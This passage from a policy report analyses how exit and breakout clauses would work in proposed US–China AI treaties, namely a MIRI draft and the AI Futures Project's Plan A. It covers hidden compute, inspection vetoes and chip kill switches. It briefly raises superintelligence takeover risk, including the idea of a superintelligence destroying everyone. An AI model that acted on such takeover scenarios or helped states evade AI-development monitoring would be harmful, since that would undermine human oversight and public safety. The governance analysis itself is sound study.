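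A treaty could require a departing state to return supplied machines or dismantle plants built under the agreement, but it could not remove the knowledge the state's scientists had gained. The requirement would also depend on the departing state's cooperation just when that state has least reason to give it. Investment treaties often contain a *survival clause*, which keeps protecting existing investments after a state withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty's clause lasts 20 years. Foreign investors can enforce such a clause through arbitration, but a technological leader could enforce one against a departing rival only by pressure or force.

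A treaty can also make exit less attractive by requiring the parties to destroy the means of returning to the race. In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to dispose of plutonium from their weapons programmes. The American plant for turning it into reactor fuel ran far over budget, and the Obama administration decided to dilute and bury the material instead. Russia objected that the United States could recover it, and suspended the agreement. The two states disagreed over what counted as irreversible even though both had more plutonium than they needed.

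A *deposit* is money or another asset that a state forfeits if it leaves or cheats. Unlike sanctions, it is in place before the breakout and needs no coalition to impose it. To deter a breakout, it would have to exceed the laggard's gain, which is 10.75 at month 12 and grows by 2 a month.

Who receives the deposit matters as much as its size. If it goes to the leader, the leader may gain by falsely accusing the laggard. At month 12 the leader gets 61.75 if both comply and 48 from an open race, so a deposit above 13.75 would make a successful false accusation worthwhile. Only a deposit between 10.75 and 13.75 deters both sides at that point, and after month 18 no amount does. The parties would do better to give the deposit to a third party or destroy it.

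Experience in trade suggests states are reluctant to collect such payments. From 1950 to 1994, members of the main trade agreement invoked its safeguard clause 150 times to raise trade barriers temporarily. They were supposed to compensate the countries they harmed or face retaliation, but Helfer reports that compensation and retaliation both became rare.

Shared benefits can discourage exit because a state that leaves loses its future share. But they depend on the supplier continuing to provide them. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later stopped observing its main limits. A laggard that gives up real options for future benefits will also want some security against the leader's exit.

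### Should a treaty allow exit at all?

Rodgers and Williams call the underlying difficulty the *irreversibility paradox*. Each government wants its rival's restraint to last but wants to be able to reverse its own if circumstances change. States therefore accept deep limits only if they can leave, but the option to leave makes those limits less secure.

*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, an economic model of this problem, finds that the possibility of exit makes it best to start with less cooperation, and that the best agreement never removes that possibility completely. The same uncertainty about future policy that makes cooperation attractive may also make a country want to leave.

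Rodgers and Williams compared six agreements on nuclear and biological weapons and concluded that the more flexible ones last longer, but their cases support this only weakly. Nearly all modern arms control treaties have the same withdrawal clause, so the clause cannot explain why some outlast others. The INF Treaty destroyed a whole class of missiles and had the most intrusive inspections of its time, yet it lasted more than 30 years. New START, which had an expiry date and let each side arrange its own forces, lasted 15 years.

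The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the only one of the six that Rodgers and Williams describe as still working fairly well. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it from the start, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The United States stayed in the treaty because it had little interest in resuming its own programme. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear expert interviewed for the study, similarly said that the long halt in producing plutonium for weapons has lasted because the states concerned do not need more. Agreements may therefore last mainly because the states involved do not want what is banned.

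The case for allowing exit is strongest before a treaty is signed. Helfer argues that exit clauses encourage more states to join and let them accept deeper commitments. Domestic politics can also require them. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged Reagan to insist on a withdrawal clause in the INF Treaty because he feared that the Soviet advantage in tanks might one day make the missiles necessary again. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that only about 6 per cent of the agreements in its sample have no withdrawal clause, no escape clause for temporary relief and no limit on their duration. A state that has no lawful way out may also cheat when the limits become too burdensome, which gives the other side less warning than a formal withdrawal would.

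The argument against easy exit is that it tempts states to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Members that expect others to leave have less reason to invest in making the agreement work. The danger is greater in a race, because a leader that expects the laggard to leave may leave first.

Two rivals do better to allow exit but make it slow. A ban on withdrawal would add little to a long enough notice period and might lead one side to refuse to sign. It would also do nothing to stop secret breakout, which is the more profitable kind of exit throughout the example. The parties therefore have more to gain from bargaining over the gap, inspection and readiness than over the right to leave.

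The table shows which kind of exit each term deters.

| Term | What it changes in the model | Deters declared exit? | Deters secret breakout? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze instead of a cap | The gap when the laggard leaves | Yes | Yes | Leaks still narrow the gap, and the laggard resents its position |
| Notice period | The leader's restart delay after a declared exit | Yes, if nearly as long as that delay | No | A state can evade it |
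| Automatic renewal with reviews | The value of staying | Yes | Partly, by removing the last round | Later concessions may put the leader off signing |
| Reasons for leaving | The political cost of exit | Weakly | No | The leaver judges its own reasons |
| Escalator clause | The time before the leader may respond | Partly | Yes, if suspicion is enough | False alarms and pretexts |
| Monitoring | The detection delay | No | Yes | It may expose the monitored state to attack |
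| Kept readiness | The restart delay | Yes | Yes | It is costly and looks like preparation to leave |
| Entry in stages | The detection delay before the leader halts | Partly | Partly | A patient cheat waits for the last stage |
| Gains undone on exit | The gap after exit | Yes, if the leaver cooperates | Only for physical assets | Knowledge remains |
| Deposit | The cost of leaving | Yes | Yes, if large enough and someone discovers the breakout | It may reward false accusations |

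## How would current AI proposals stand up to opportunistic exit?

No agreement yet limits AI development in the United States or China. Two detailed proposals would, but both have gaps that a patient rival could use. A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would make a departing state give up its AI chips, but it would let the United States and China each veto inspections of its own sites. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let each side destroy the other's newest computers if the deal collapsed, but the trailing side would keep the knowledge it had gained.

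### What have the two governments agreed?

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither step limits what companies may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

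On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel, said the US and China would also share methods of testing advanced models. He expected them to keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

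Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. They also discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, and the dispute over chips continued, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

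In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States, the technological leader, was the reluctant side, as Aarne and Petrie's analysis suggests it might be. Xi's position is consistent with fear of the technology, but also with a wish to slow the United States.

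The most specific plan for slowing down comes from the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause but proposed new legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require leading companies to assess their risks and accept outside testing and resident evaluators, and it would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

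American legislation does not rely on a promise that China could break. The risk is that the United States, as the leader, slows down alone. If each wait stopped all progress and China kept its pace, three waits would set the United States back six to nine months, roughly its whole present lead. The actual delay would be shorter because most work would continue during a wait. For the same reason, the United States could return to full speed almost immediately, which is an advantage over any pause that shuts data centres or disperses staff.

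### What would the MIRI draft limit?

The MIRI draft aims to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), measures training by the number of arithmetic operations and compares chips with the H100, a widely used Nvidia model.

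| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; American and Chinese inspectors must approve runs above 10²² |
| Further training of an older model | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in declared sites open to inspectors, within 120 days |
| Making new chips | Allowed under monitoring |
| Research | Bans or controls on work that makes general AI more capable, improves AI chips or helps to evade inspection |
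| Duration | Unlimited, with a review conference every three years |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips |

The limit on training compute for new models is about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used, so companies in both countries would have to stop training frontier models, but they could keep running the ones they had. The United States and China would form an Executive Council whose decisions need the consent of both, though they could later admit other members.

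In this report's terms, the draft is close to a freeze, which should protect the leader. Yet Scher and colleagues admit that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies would keep their better existing models but could no longer use their extra chips to pull further ahead. Inspection could also help the laggard learn. A state training a model with more than 10²² operations would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body, which would pass the information to both governments. The code could use only approved methods, which limits what a rival would learn from it.

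Scher and colleagues accept the loss because they consider a race far more dangerous. They also doubt that the lead is worth much, since they estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

They suggest reaching the treaty in stages. They list hotlines between American and Chinese officials among the steps governments could take today, so the September agreement matches the start of their plan. Training limits would enter negotiations only in the third of six stages.

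### What would Plan A do?

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China sign first, and other countries that have large AI programmes or help make chips join later. Each government regulates its own companies while the others check the results.

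Plan A assumes that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments can declare. Inspection equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. Companies would publish their research so that none could hide a dangerous breakthrough.

Computing power would keep growing under the deal, which would normally shorten the time a cheater needs. The plan would therefore make this growth reversible. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computers the other had built since signing. It could use switches built into the chips, or the data centres could be placed in third countries within its reach. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Destroying an empty building there would be less likely to start a war than bombing one in the rival's own territory.

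Much of what Plan A needs does not exist. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project acknowledges in its own assessment that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Friedman objects that the scenario still goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

### If the laggard breaks out in secret

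Under the MIRI draft, the laggard would have to hide chips, people or both. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their estimate of chip speed, 1,000 hidden chips could perform ten times the permitted training in about four months, if they worked together as efficiently as a small group. That is about three times the training compute DeepSeek-V3 used, so the danger would come from combining such a site with better methods.

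A state could also cheat with computers it had declared. The draft lets companies keep running old models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think those models could do much to advance superintelligence. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a government could use permitted models for banned research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI could automate much of its own development, it would become necessary to control how models are run, and that these controls would be more invasive.

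The draft sets short deadlines for when one state suspects another. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. If the Executive Council orders a challenge inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. But the Council needs consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection of itself, or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote against it. With only two members, the equivalent would be that an inspection goes ahead unless both object.

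Force is the remaining option. The draft allows any member to take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence, without the Council's approval. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres, and the other members promise not to retaliate. After a long halt, the leader could therefore stop the laggard instead of having to win a race against it. But the draft's precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and neither country had nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb data centres in China, which has them, is much less credible.

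The leader also has no clear right to resume its own work. General treaty law would probably let it suspend its obligations after a serious breach, but the draft has no clause that says so. If the leader followed the withdrawal rules, it would have to wait 12 months and surrender its chips. In the illustrative model, the laggard would then work alone for at least 15 months (three before discovery and 12 of notice) instead of seven. An escalator clause would give the leader a clear right to resume.

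Plan A leaves a secret project with little computing power. The scenario includes a Chinese project hidden under a hydroelectric dam. The AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of success below 10 per cent.

That estimate does not settle whether a laggard would try. A laggard may gain even if its project fails, because the deal slows the leader in the meantime. In the illustrative model, a laggard that is 12 months behind gets 6 from an open race. Suppose it joins a cap and runs a secret project with a 10 per cent chance of success. After a year the project either succeeds, which is worth 80 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, or fails and the leader discovers it. An open race then begins with the laggard only six months behind, which is worth 12. The laggard's payoff is

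0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 12 = 18.8,

or about three times what it would get by racing from the start. Even a project with no chance of success would leave it with 12. The leader would get 43.2, compared with 54 from racing at once, so it would regret having signed.

Honest membership is still worth 33.25 to the laggard, so a laggard that expects discovery does better to comply. With the same 10 per cent chance of success, cheating is the better choice only if the chance that the leader would discover a failed project and end the deal is below about a quarter. Inspectors therefore need to find failing projects as well as dangerous ones, and the leader has to respond to both. If the leader ignored a small, hopeless project, the laggard would risk almost nothing by trying again.

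### If the laggard catches up and then leaves openly

The MIRI draft is strongest against this kind of exit. A state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests", the wording the United States used to leave the ABM Treaty. It must give 12 months' notice, twice as long as that treaty required. During that year it must either disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making machines or move them to a place the Executive Council approves. After leaving, it remains open to attack if it works towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found little precedent for terms this strict.

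This clause is weak, like any that needs the leaver's cooperation, because a government that has decided to race will not hand over its chips. If that government is American or Chinese, it also stays on the Executive Council during the notice year, and the draft does not suspend its veto. It could therefore reject every proposed destination for its chips until the year was over. A simple fix would be to take away the veto of any member that has given notice.

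Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures. Each government could install switches inside the other's data centres, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. They left these out because they wanted only minimal deterrence, and secure versions may take two to five years to develop.

Plan A includes such measures, and their effect depends on when the laggard leaves. If it leaves soon after signing, destroying the new computers returns both sides to their old ones. By the square-root rule used earlier, China's own research would then run at about 43 per cent of the American speed. If shared research had closed the gap completely and the leader needed four months to restart, the laggard would be 1.7 months ahead when the leader resumed. The leader would catch up about three months later.

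By 2040 this would no longer hold. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so few of the chips from 2029 would still be in use. Destroying everything built since then would leave both countries with almost no computing power for AI. They would then race to rebuild, which favours whoever has the better chip factories. The destruction would also shut down the AI services that both economies had come to depend on. These losses should make both sides reluctant to leave, but they would also make a false alarm extremely damaging.

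### If the leader leaves

The same MIRI rules would apply to the United States, and only China could do much to enforce them against it. The United States has most of the world's advanced AI chips, so it would have to give up the most and would have the least reason to comply. The laggard would be relying on a promise that the leader could break with a year's notice, perhaps after an election. A waiting period of several years would help, as it did under the Paris Agreement.

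The leader might also leave the treaty out of fear. Scher and colleagues expect that governments may one day weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A leader that can neither inspect a suspicious site nor safely bomb it might choose to end the treaty and build. It would be leaving because the inspection rules had failed, but its exit would look like opportunism to the laggard.

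Plan A gives the laggard more protection, because China could destroy American computers built under the deal. The leader would still have its older computers and its advantage in making new ones, at least in the early years. The United States would also hold two presidential elections, in 2032 and 2036, between the signing and the restart in 2040. A president who wanted to leave the deal would have to accept losing the newest data centres.

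However, the switches would tempt a departing government to destroy its rival's computers first and save its own. If it had secretly disabled the switches in its own chips, it could gain in a day the kind of lead that the cap takes years to provide. Chips that stop working unless both governments keep renewing their licences would be safer than chips that stop on command, because a government that blocked its rival's signal would shut down its own computers. Inspectors could also test a random sample of chips to confirm that the locks still worked.

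### If a member complies while building capacity

A state could prepare to leave the MIRI treaty without breaking it. The draft allows members to make chips and presumes that sales between members will be approved. It bans research into better chips, but a state could still make more of the existing kind. Inspectors would see each new data centre, but that would not slow the laggard's preparations.

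Scher and colleagues find it "especially concerning" that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. Their draft treaty therefore requires the Executive Council's consent for every transfer of chip-making machines. It also lets the Council cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling before a withdrawal. But the cap is optional and needs consensus, so a state that is building up its industry could veto it. Negotiators could remove this weakness by writing a cap into the treaty and requiring consensus to raise it.

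A state's capacity depends on skilled people as well as computers. The draft encourages AI research in fields such as medicine and robotics, where engineers could stay in practice, much as underground testing kept American weapons laboratories ready after 1963. Banning such work would sacrifice many benefits, and the leader would want the same reserve of skilled people. Inspectors could interview researchers about their work, as the draft proposes, but this would not reduce the researchers' skills.

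Plan A deliberately lets computing power grow and relies on destroying it if the deal fails. A switch in a chip would not affect the factory that made the chip, the power station that supplied it or the engineers who ran it. One person who worked on the scenario prefers a variant that restricts the supply of computing power and leaves algorithms freer, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. This variant would reduce the capacity a state could lawfully build up, but would make any secret improvement in software more valuable.

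The table compares the two proposals in each case.

| Case | MIRI draft | Plan A | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard breaks out secretly | Chip registers and inspections, but each main power can veto an inspection of itself | Secret projects have little computing power | Inspections go ahead unless both governments object, and the injured side may resume |
| Laggard catches up and leaves openly | A year's notice and surrender of chips | The rival destroys the new computers | A member that gives notice loses its veto |
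| Leader leaves | The same terms, with only China able to enforce them | China destroys the new American computers | A waiting period, and chips that need licences from both sides |
| Member complies while building | An optional limit on chip production, which the builder can veto | The rival can destroy computers but not factories or skills | A production limit in the treaty text |

### How does AI differ from ships and warheads?

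A country cannot return an idea the way it can scrap a battleship or dismantle a radar while its rival watches. A laggard that left Plan A could therefore keep everything the leader's companies had published under the plan's publication rule, even if it lost every new computer to the plan's switches.

Secrecy would have its own drawbacks. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted researchers to stop sharing advances altogether and proposed that American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories. A co-author of the plan replied that limits on sharing would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant argued that if both governments learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, each could use it in secret.

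Progress in software is also much harder to see than a ship under construction. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI falls threefold each year. If that continued in secret, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. The work could then move from a site inspectors could probably find to one they would probably miss. A single discovery can bring faster progress, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

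The MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice when they change jobs. Inspectors never needed to track naval architects this way. Such monitoring would probably expose a large secret programme, but it might miss a few people working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers.

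The remaining difference is whether a short lead decides the contest. Nuclear rivals could tolerate being a few months behind because each could still retaliate. An AI system that found a way to disable an opponent's weapons or computers could remove that protection, and a lead of weeks might then decide the contest. If powerful AI instead spread through factories and armies over years, a laggard that briefly got ahead would probably lose its advantage, as happens in Gan's simulation when the laggard's own research is slow.

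Scher and colleagues take a third view, that the race is "lose-lose" because the first superintelligence would destroy everyone, including its makers. They call the incentive to cheat an illusion. A government that agreed with them would have no reason to break out, and the treaty would need inspections mainly to reassure that government's rival. But the draft treaty also has to restrain governments that think they could control superintelligence, and its vetoes protect such a government most if it is American or Chinese.
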